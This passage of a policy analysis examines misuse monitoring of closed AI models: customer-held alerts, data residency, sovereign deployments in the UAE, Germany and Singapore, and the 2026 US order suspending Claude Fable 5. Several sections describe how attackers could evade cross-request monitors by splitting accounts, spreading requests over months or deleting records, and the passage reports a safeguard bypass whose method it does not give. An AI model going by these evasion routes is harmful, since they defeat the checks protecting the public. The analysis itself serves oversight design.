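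If the provider holds the records, its software can combine all 40 requests as long as something links the accounts, such as a shared payment card or internet address. But if the attacker opened two accounts with Anthropic and three with AWS, Anthropic would have 16 requests and AWS 24, and their estimates would be 0.7 and 5 percent respectively. Combining requests also fails if the provider stores too few of them. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, so it would have none of these 40 requests to analyse later.

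When customers hold the records, the result depends on whose accounts the attacker uses. If a dishonest employee uses five accounts at one customer, that customer's storage contains all 40 requests and the software can reach 78 percent. If the attacker has stolen one login from each of five customers, each customer's storage contains only eight requests. The software could still connect them if it kept a summary from each customer. Both companies describe detecting misuse across accounts, but neither has said whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers.

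An attacker can also hide the pattern by spreading requests over a long period. If the software analysed a 30-day window of traffic and the attacker spread the 40 requests over six months, it would have only about seven to analyse at once. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its window. Keeping the length secret makes it harder for attackers to plan around the window, but also harder for customers to judge their protection.

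The example somewhat overstates how well the software would perform, because it treats every request as independent evidence. Requests from one project tend to resemble each other, so the real odds would rise more slowly. Even at 78 percent, more than one in five projects with this pattern would be innocent. For instance, the hospital may have hired someone to test its defences.

### Who reads the false alarms

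Neither company has published an error rate for monitoring across requests. Anthropic has published a figure for Fable 5's immediate safeguards, which Forrester reports affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions, including some harmless ones. These safeguards can pass a request to a weaker model automatically, so a mistake is annoying but doesn't need investigating. A person has to read each alert about a pattern across requests, so these alerts must be much rarer.

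Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank has 20,000 employees who use Claude, and the software assesses each person's recent activity once every working day. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless employees each day, the bank gets 20 false alerts a day, which take five hours to check at 15 minutes each. If one employee a month misuses the model, the staff will read about 420 false alerts for each true one. An error rate of 1 percent would mean 200 false alerts a day and require more than six full-time reviewers.

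At the lower error rate, a provider with 500 such customers would get 10,000 false alerts a day and need more than 300 people to read them. Under Anthropic's new system, the customers do this work instead. Gogia says zero data retention moves the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it.

The bank's staff may also review alerts better, because they know who is supposed to be testing the bank's defences. Anthropic says many customers wanted their own people to review alerts because they handle privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports and other material that only certain people may read. A large bank already employs security staff with the right clearances, but a district hospital might have one IT manager, who would soon start ignoring the alerts because most would be false.

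### What each party can see

The customer's own government can often demand records from companies in its territory, so the location of the records also affects what that government can find out. The table is based on the assumption that its law allows such demands and that the monitoring works as the companies describe.

| Arrangement | Provider | Customer | Customer's government |
|---|---|---|---|
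| Zero data retention, single requests checked | Classifier results, but no stored text | Whatever it records itself | Whatever the customer has recorded |
| Anthropic stores everything for 30 days | Approved staff can read some text, mainly what software has flagged | Whatever it records itself | The customer's own records; has to approach Anthropic for the rest |
| AWS stores everything for up to 30 days | AWS staff can read flagged text; Anthropic cannot | Whatever it records itself | The customer's own records; has to approach AWS for the rest |
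| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Staff cannot read text; unclear whether they learn of alerts | All stored text and alerts | Both, by demanding them from the customer |
| Private Safety Processing | Category and severity of alerts | All stored text and full alerts | Both, by demanding them from the customer |

Moving records from the provider to the customer makes them harder for a foreign company to read but may make them easier for the local police to seize. A bank may accept this, since its regulator can inspect its files anyway. It would be worse for a newspaper in a country that prosecutes journalists. Under zero data retention, the newspaper could choose to keep no record of what its reporters asked, but the new systems require a searchable record. The newspaper could decline to use them, but once the temporary arrangement ends, it might lose access to the best models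 or have to let the provider store its prompts.

Individual users have no such choice, because neither system covers consumer accounts. If a reporter pays for Claude herself, Anthropic stores her conversations under its normal terms.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customer-held monitoring works best when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its login details or an agent has broken into one of its databases. But if the bank's managers ordered the break-in, the alert would go to people who already knew about it.

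The provincial police department that used a model to track people from their social media posts would be such a customer. Under Anthropic's system, the department would receive any Safety Case about its own tracking and could ignore it. There might not be one, because the threats Anthropic lists are hacking, biological weapons and stolen logins. The list isn't complete, but nothing in it suggests the software would detect police surveillance.

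OpenAI's system is stronger here, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can suspend the customer. However, OpenAI can't tell from these alone whether the department is tracking someone unlawfully or searching for a missing child. The department could appeal a suspension by showing its records, but it adopted the system to keep those records private. An innocent law firm would face a harder choice between revealing clients' documents and perhaps losing the service.

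Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero data retention, and that Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. But the new system's announcement doesn't explain whether Anthropic also receives the alerts, or what happens to a customer who ignores them. On Bedrock, AWS can email a customer to ask for an explanation of a suspected violation, and can suspend one who doesn't reply, but a customer could still send a false explanation.

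A dishonest customer could also use its control of the storage to tamper with the evidence, either by deleting incriminating records before the software analyses them or by withdrawing the software's access to the keys. The provider could detect crude tampering by comparing the number of stored records with the number of requests it billed, much as Microsoft used business records to check the reports about Unit 8200. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether its system makes this comparison.

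Screening customers carefully before giving them access reduces these risks, and may be the main protection against dishonest customers. But screening gets harder when the approved customer has customers of its own. Anthropic lets some companies with products built on Claude extend zero data retention to their own eligible business customers. The operator of the chikungunya platform had used such terms at another company to hide what its scientists were asking. To keep out customers like this, Anthropic would have to rely on its partners to screen users as carefully as it does.

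Gogia thinks the basic design is entirely feasible, since security companies have long worked with signals derived from data rather than the data itself. He thinks the hard part is for an outsider to verify that the software catches what it should and doesn't reveal more than the company promises. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, expects such systems to make AI easier to adopt in finance and health care, but advises each organisation to check its own legal obligations. Neither analyst had tested either system.

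### Where data is and who can read it

Importers often ask for data residency when they want to keep a foreign company or government from reading their data. The dispute over Bedrock in June showed the difference. AWS told customers that their data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, writing for the research firm Securosis, thought both statements could be true if the records were kept in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers accessed them there. A German company's prompts could then stay in Frankfurt and still be available to someone in San Francisco.

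Conversely, if OpenAI stores records in the United States for a customer in another country, but only the customer can decrypt them, OpenAI's staff can't read them. For a customer worried about foreign access, this could be safer than unencrypted storage at home run by a foreign company.

Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, an American law under which US authorities can demand data that American companies control, even on servers in other countries. He asked whether Anthropic would resist pressure from the US government to hand over customers' data. Moving the servers to Germany doesn't remove this concern, because whether the law applies depends on who controls the data.

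Customer-held keys offer more protection, since an order to the provider would produce only encrypted text. But the monitoring software has to read the text, so the customer must let it use the keys. The protection then depends on whether the provider, under orders from its government, could change the software or use the same access to read the records itself. Confidential computing is meant to make that difficult, but customers have little evidence to judge whether it does until the companies publish detailed designs.

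The storage location can also be uncertain. AWS lets customers send requests to whichever of several regions has spare capacity, and stores the retained prompts and answers in the region that processed them. A company that uses this option and promises its clients that their data stays in one country would need to check where each request can go.

A prompt is exposed while the model is answering it, even with perfect control over stored records. The text is then on a machine run by the provider or a cloud company, and a government that could not unlock old records might order the company to start copying new ones. Avoiding that risk may require an installation cut off from the developer, which would also end the developer's monitoring.

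## Closed models adapted for and hosted inside other countries

A government that wants to use a closed foreign model may ask the developer to change how the model behaves, where it runs, or both. OpenAI offers both through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Other companies mostly offer a choice of location, from local storage to machines with no connection to the developer.

### What a government may change in ChatGPT

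OpenAI launched the programme in May 2025. It planned to work with the US government to help countries build data centres and give their citizens a customised ChatGPT. The countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. OpenAI said it wanted to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as including preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out how far a local version may differ from the global one. Governments can ask for local languages and accents, local teaching material, and answers that respect local law and reflect cultural norms. The limits come from the Model Spec, a public document describing how OpenAI intends its models to behave, which it trains them to follow.

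Some limits apply wherever OpenAI's models run. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to manipulate or exclude people or to erode participation in civic life, and commits to protecting users' privacy.

OpenAI promises more for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit or add information, it promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information was omitted or added and why.

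If a user in a country that bans criticism of its royal family asked about the king's wealth, ChatGPT would give the information the law allowed and say that it had left out criticism of the royal family because of national law. The user would at least know to look elsewhere. DeepSeek's app, by contrast, replaced answers about Tiananmen Square with an apology.

These extra promises may not cover a version that OpenAI builds for a government's staff, or one that a local company offers under its own name. Either version would still have to respect the limits on persecution and surveillance, but OpenAI has not clearly promised that the version would present facts in a balanced way.

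### The Estonian school version

Estonia's education ministry provides ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities, through the AI Leap foundation. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT Edu reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers there. OpenAI is adapting it to Estonia's curricula and teaching methods.

Much of this adaptation should be uncontroversial. A student who asks for the solution to an equation might instead get a hint in Estonian that uses the method Estonian schools teach. History is harder to adapt. Estonia regards its annexation by the Soviet Union in 1940 as the start of an illegal occupation, a description Russia's government rejects. ChatGPT could follow the Estonian curriculum without stating anything false, but a curriculum also determines which events get the most attention. OpenAI would have to decide when a difference in emphasis becomes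 a change in the balance of facts.

OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying how the tool affects students' learning, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings. The study isn't designed to check whether the local version follows the Model Spec. But thousands of teachers use the local version and can compare its answers with ordinary ChatGPT's, so a political slant would be hard to hide.

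The same education programme includes Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose governments restrict political speech much more tightly than Estonia's. OpenAI's limits on localisation would therefore face a far harder test in such countries than in Estonia. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. OpenAI's progress report doesn't mention any local restrictions on content there.

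### The reported version for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published its principles, the news site Semafor reported, citing OpenAI officials, that the company was designing a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT for the UAE government to use (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI's partner was G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

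The more controversial details come from unnamed people, some of whom said the model would accommodate the UAE's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI may not have agreed to this. The two sides were still working out the details, and OpenAI does not appear to have since confirmed any political content or announced the finished model.

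The public in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to comply with Emirati laws that prohibit certain content and to tell users when a restriction applied.

OpenAI might not break its own principles by granting the reported wish. For example, an official who asked for a summary of foreign criticism of the UAE might get only the government's replies. That would clearly be unacceptable in the consumer product, but a one-sided briefing for an official is neither persecution nor mass surveillance. Using the model to write government messages meant to mislead citizens would come closer to a forbidden use.

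Political training would also make OpenAI's disclosure rule harder to apply. When a filter deletes a paragraph, software can record the deletion and add a notice automatically. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts its models through post-training, which changes what they tend to write. A model trained to favour the monarchy's view may never produce the paragraph a filter would have deleted, so there is no deletion to report. Disclosure would then require the model to detect and describe its own slant.

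### Who could check the limits

Anyone with an account can test the public version of ChatGPT. A researcher could ask the same few hundred questions in Arabic and English, from Abu Dhabi and from London, and compare the answers. Both languages are necessary because a model's answers can depend on the language of the question. In CAISI's tests, Kimi repeated the Chinese government's position much more often in Chinese than in English.

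Hardly anyone outside the project could check a version reserved for Emirati officials. OpenAI could test it, but it has a financial interest. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Albergotti reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion when the story appeared. OpenAI has promised to keep sharing what it learns about localisation, but its principles don't provide for an outside auditor.

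Testers can't check compliance with the ban on mass surveillance by asking the model questions, because the ban concerns what people do with the answers. An official could use a perfectly balanced chatbot to sort intercepted messages. To notice this, OpenAI would need some record of how officials use the model. Whether it could get one depends on where the model runs and who runs it.

### Regional data residency

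The smallest change is to keep a customer's data in a chosen region while OpenAI continues to run the service. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) describes an option for API customers to have their requests handled in Europe with zero data retention. For ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI first offered only local storage of conversations and files. By October 2025, customers could choose storage in nine more countries, including Britain, India and the UAE.

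A model may process data outside the country where the data is stored. VentureBeat pointed out in 2025 that ChatGPT's data residency option covered only stored data, so a conversation could leave the region while the model was answering. For some connections to other companies' software, residency was available only in the United States. In January 2026 OpenAI began offering eligible ChatGPT customers data processing within the United States or Europe.

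Britain's Ministry of Justice agreed to give 2,500 employees ChatGPT Enterprise, with the option of storing data in the UK. OpenAI lists the UK separately from Europe in its storage options, so the ministry's conversations might be stored in Britain but processed elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* mentions the risk of US access under the CLOUD Act, but says a potentially bigger risk is that a foreign government could stop an American company from providing the service.

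OpenAI keeps most of its control under data residency because it still runs the models. It can update them, apply its usage policy and suspend accounts. OpenAI doesn't mention misuse monitoring in its residency announcement, so it is unclear where the classifiers run and whether staff in California may see an alert about a German customer. For API customers in Europe, residency also comes with zero data retention, so a customer who only wanted local processing also gets less monitoring.

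### Stargate UAE

A developer can run a data centre day to day even when it is in another country. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a consortium led by G42 with American partners. One part of the project, Stargate UAE, could reach 1 gigawatt. G42 is paying for it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to The Decoder.

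Stargate UAE isn't serving users yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and that the site is entering commissioning. The rest of the campus may differ from the original plan. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the war with Iran led the UAE to rethink how and where to build such infrastructure.

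If OpenAI runs the models as planned, its classifiers could work in Abu Dhabi as they do in Texas, and it could update the models or suspend a customer without asking G42. The host government would still control the territory and could, in an extreme case, seize the machines. OpenAI's published security approach mainly addresses this kind of danger. OpenAI promises that nobody will access its models without its direct approval, and that it will use hardware-based protections and assess the risks before each deployment of a new model. It also warns that some advanced models may be too risky for some locations, so a country could help pay for a data centre and still not get the best model.

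The security document covers misuse by the host government in much less detail. It doesn't explain who would review a suspicious request from an Emirati ministry or whether the alert would leave the country. OpenAI's limits on persecution and mass surveillance would apply, but the company has not explained how it would enforce them against a government whose national security adviser chairs OpenAI's local partner.

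The UAE also hopes to provide data services to Africa and India from the campus. If it does, a request from the hospital in Nairobi could reach an American company's model in Abu Dhabi, and the hospital would have to consider Emirati law as well as American law.

### OpenAI for Germany

The German plan gives OpenAI less control over its models, even though Germany is a close American ally. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for government employees and research institutions (SAP, 2025). SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would host it on Microsoft's Azure technology, and SAP planned to expand Delos's data centres to 4,000 AI processors.

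The companies planned to launch the service in 2026 but do not appear to have announced that it is running. BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity* reports that the Delos data centres were still in final preparation in January, and that the Stuttgart state theatre began piloting Microsoft's office software and some Azure services in May. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, an undated guide, lists dozens of available Azure services, but not the one through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models.

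Delos differs from an ordinary Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt because Microsoft doesn't run it. According to Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024), Delos owns the infrastructure, runs the platform and licenses the products, while Microsoft supplies the technology. Security-cleared German staff from another company, Arvato Systems, do the daily work. The guide adds that the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, monitors and controls all traffic leaving the cloud. German authorities also audit software updates, and the cloud can keep working without them in a crisis.

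These arrangements would affect misuse monitoring. Suppose a classifier flags a request from a police force that uses OpenAI for Germany. On ordinary Azure, Microsoft's systems and staff would handle the alert. On Delos, the BSI, a German agency, controls outgoing traffic, so it could block an alert to Microsoft or OpenAI. If OpenAI wanted to suspend the police force, it would probably have to ask Delos to do so. If OpenAI improved the classifier, German authorities might have to approve the new version first.

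SAP and OpenAI have not explained how they would handle any of this. In the announcement, they promise that AI will be used "safely and responsibly" but don't mention classifiers or alerts. They also don't say whether OpenAI's usage policy, Microsoft's code of conduct or Delos's own terms would apply. The choice could matter because Microsoft uses its own rules when it sells OpenAI's models on Azure.

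Germany has also prepared for a cut-off from outside. In November 2025, Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe. It also announced an alliance with a French counterpart, Bleu, for other crises. A cloud that can keep running when the American government wants to stop it will also make it harder for an American developer to cut off a user who breaks its rules. The agreement covers Microsoft's services, though, and neither company has announced a similar one for OpenAI's models.

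Some critics in Germany think Delos would still leave the state too dependent on Microsoft, while others question how the government negotiated the deal. *Sondersitzung des IT-Planungsrates* (2024), a letter to the council that coordinates public IT, accused the federal chancellery of pressing the states to sign hasty contracts despite unresolved legal and security concerns. Members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, complained that the government had answered their questions evasively and that the council published only its decisions. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* warns that the CLOUD Act could apply. This objection is weaker than for ordinary Azure because a German company would hold the data, but Delos would still need Microsoft's updates in the long run.

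German authorities have alternatives to OpenAI for Germany. A study by the research centre Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT found that most of the language models in the federal systems it examined ran on the government's own hardware, and that agencies could replace them with little or moderate effort. OpenAI for Germany might give these agencies a stronger model but less independence.

### Gemini on disconnected hardware

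Google sells a version of its cloud, called Google Distributed Cloud, that customers install on their own premises. In the connected form, Google supplies and manages the software, and the customer looks after hardware that Google has certified. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that the Gemini models run in virtual machines that use confidential computing to keep the hardware's owner out. The other form is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to Google.

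SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August 2025 that Google had made Gemini generally available on air-gapped hardware. One of the first customers was the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), an agency in Singapore's defence ministry. Two years earlier, CSIT (2023) had announced a trial of the hardware for processing sensitive data in isolation from the public internet. Two civilian agencies also signed up: GovTech, which builds digital services for the government, and HTX, which develops technology for the police and other security services. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reports that all three planned to use Gemini for AI agents.

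Google and Microsoft are both suppliers. Microsoft (2026) announced that customers with highly secure systems could run large models on their own hardware even when completely disconnected.

Updating an isolated system takes physical work. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how a customer first installs the software. Someone downloads it on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive and carries the drive to the isolated site. Staff there check that the copy is intact by comparing a checksum, a short code calculated from the file.

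Responsibility for later updates depends on who operates the system. Customers can have Google operate it. Those who don't must download new versions themselves after Google notifies them, under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*. Google can require this by contract, but it can't install updates remotely and would have difficulty checking remotely whether the customer had installed them. It isn't public who operates CSIT's system, although Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* describes the product as fully managed.

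The table below combines information the companies have published with inferences from each design. The entries for Stargate UAE and OpenAI for Germany describe plans.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Where a misuse alert can go | Who can update the model or cut off a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with regional data residency | OpenAI | To OpenAI; the announcement doesn't specify the country | OpenAI |
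| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | To OpenAI, unless the final terms prevent it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI for Germany | Delos, with staff from Arvato Systems | To Delos; abroad only if German authorities let it through | Delos, with updates audited by German authorities |
| Gemini, connected | Google manages the software; the customer keeps the hardware | Possibly to Google, over the connection | Google, while the connection lasts |
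| Gemini, air-gapped | Google or the customer, on site | Only to people on site | Whoever operates it on site |

### What a disconnected model keeps and loses

Suppose HTX receives the spreadsheet of social media posts that the provincial police officer wanted sorted. If Gemini was trained to refuse such a task, it will still refuse in an isolated building. A classifier could also run there and block the request. But Google would not know about the request, and whoever operates the system would decide whether anyone investigates.

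Isolation also prevents Google from comparing this customer's requests with other customers'. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, Google can quickly change its own service, but the isolated copy stays vulnerable until someone brings in a new version. If the customer breaks the contract, Google can refuse further support but can't remotely switch the model off.

Some of these losses are less serious than they sound. A criminal in another country can't open an account on CSIT's machines, and the people who can use them are mostly government employees whom the agency can identify. The main remaining risks are a dishonest employee and an agency that itself does harm. An isolated system also doesn't receive bad updates automatically. A disconnected copy of GPT-4o would not have received the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering to users unless somebody installed it.

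An isolated closed model also differs from a downloaded one. Google knows which agencies have Gemini and has contracts with them, whereas Meta didn't know that Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT until the researchers published a paper. Google's terms also give customers a small financial incentive not to change the software, because Google's promise to protect them against certain intellectual property claims doesn't cover claims arising from their own changes or from versions Google no longer supports.

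The hardware matters more than the contract if a customer wants to remove the model's refusals. Unlike someone who has downloaded a model, a customer with a well-protected copy of Gemini would first have to extract the weights. Confidential virtual machines, which Google uses in the connected form, should make this difficult for an ordinary company. Such protection is less certain to hold against an intelligence agency that has the machine in its own building and years to work on it. If the weights leaked, the closed model would in effect become an open-weight one, without the preparation a developer might do before a planned release.

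### Why governments and developers disagree about monitoring

Governments have good reason not to let a foreign company read their officials' prompts. A trade ministry might use a model to prepare for negotiations with the United States, and its prompts would reveal what it was willing to give up. Even if the developer looked only for misuse, its own government might demand the records. The US government would be very unlikely to let a Chinese company review its officials' prompts, whatever assurances the company gave.

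Governments also object to a company deciding what counts as misuse. If a court has authorised the police to track a suspect, the police will not see why a developer in San Francisco should be able to stop them. A mistaken suspension could also harm a hospital or tax office that depends on the model.

Developers answer that a government customer can still be dangerous. An employee may misuse the model, someone may steal a login, or the government itself may order something the developer forbids. Unit 8200 belonged to a defence ministry, and Microsoft cut it off only after journalists revealed what it was storing. If the ministry had kept the recordings on disconnected machines, Microsoft might have had no business records to compare with the journalists' account and no service to disable. The people under surveillance would have had even less chance of getting a foreign company to act.

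The developers' argument is strongest when applied to state surveillance, but monitoring such as Anthropic's mainly targets hacking, biological weapons and stolen logins. These dangers justify close monitoring of a public service with millions of unknown users, but are a weaker reason to monitor a small isolated network whose users have all passed security checks. Even there, one employee with a very capable model could do serious damage.

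OpenAI's security approach suggests that it may keep the most dangerous models out of some places. Governments would then have to choose between more privacy and a better model. Withholding the models protects the developer's weights and reduces the risk of harm from misuse, but it would give countries that already distrust foreign suppliers more reason to use downloadable models.

### Local reviewers and other compromises

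One compromise is to have people with a local security clearance do the work that the developer's staff would normally do. Delos already uses such staff to operate its cloud. On ordinary Azure, Microsoft's reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area are based there, but they work for Microsoft. For OpenAI for Germany, nobody has announced a team of cleared reviewers to read flagged prompts and decide whether an office had broken the rules.

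A domestic public body could also review alerts. Germany already has some of the oversight this would need, since the BSI controls the traffic leaving Delos and German authorities audit the updates. adesso, one of Delos's partners, also advertises that the authorities control updates. But these checks are designed to protect the state against leaks and harmful software, not to detect a police force using AI to follow journalists.

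No country in these examples appears to have assigned a domestic body to review misuse alerts from a foreign developer's model. Germany's BSI would have a conflict of interest in reviewing police misuse, because it answers largely to the interior ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police. A data protection authority or a parliamentary committee would be more independent, but would need technical staff and the right to see secret material.

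A third possibility is to let only a short alert leave the country. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing would send the company just the alert's category and severity. The BSI could inspect a two-field message much more easily than a file of prompts, and OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong. This would suit a connected cloud such as Delos, but on CSIT's isolated machines someone would have to carry the alerts out by hand, with the agency's consent.

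A domestic reviewer would also need the power to act. This should be possible on Delos, because the German operator could suspend an office's access without waiting for OpenAI or Microsoft. If a defence agency runs its own installation, the reviewer might have to order the agency to switch off the model.

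## The June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from Claude Fable 5

Anyone who relies on a closed foreign model also depends on the government of the developer's country. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone within five hours. It restored them on 1 July with a new safeguard that customers did not have to install and could not refuse.

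### From release to return

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government when it released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company asked for contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had given access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved.

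Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable in its first days and found a way round its safeguards, which Amazon reported to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

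On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take them down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June. On 26 June a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American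 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In July the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order beforehand, and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

### Why the order reached foreigners inside the United States

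The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

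Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might obtain. Lutnick cited that risk but required a licence for every foreign person, including citizens of America's closest allies.

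The order applied to some foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a French colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers foreigners on temporary visas, including some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign and had no time to build a nationality check. Its usual checks are designed to exclude customers in certain countries, and a phone number or billing address in Chicago doesn't show whether the customer is American.

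Lawyers disagree about whether using a model through an API is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because the user never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department took a similar view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

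The government could argue that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign companies can distil a model by training their own on its answers. The deemed-export rule weakens this argument, because it exempts compiled software even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a more promising argument. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. On that theory, the government could justify blocking all foreign use, even for translation and tax questions, only if Fable's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

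An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question remains open.

### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amazon's method made a cyberweapon operable. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). An official told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Scoop*, 2026).

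Anthropic described the method as little more than an ordinary request to check code for flaws. On the night of the shutdown, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Its later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5.

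Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon had the original report and could have contradicted it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's letter gave no technical details.

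The evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers obtained, but officials may have been more concerned about what the finding implied. Fable's safeguards were supposed to keep the public from using the model's exceptional hacking skills, and someone had bypassed them within days. If officials were worried about what the next bypass would release, it hardly matters that Kimi K2.7 could match what the first one released.

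Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method got some of these through while dangerous requests remained blocked. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that would unlock hacking help in general, though Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards nobody could get round. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build these, so the same demand would keep every advanced model off the market.

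The government didn't apply the order to every model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called a "Radical Left AI company". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

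### Recall and repair

Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening because it ran only on servers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Relay customers in China lost access too, because the relay operators had no working account left to switch to.

During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but that figure doesn't show how well it would handle other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8. From 1 July it covered everyone who used Fable through Anthropic's own services, wherever they were, and the cloud companies were to follow as quickly as possible.

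The repair made the product worse for some honest users, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. A programmer in Nairobi who had never tried to get round a safeguard would now get the weaker model's answer more often, with no say in the change and no option to keep the old version.

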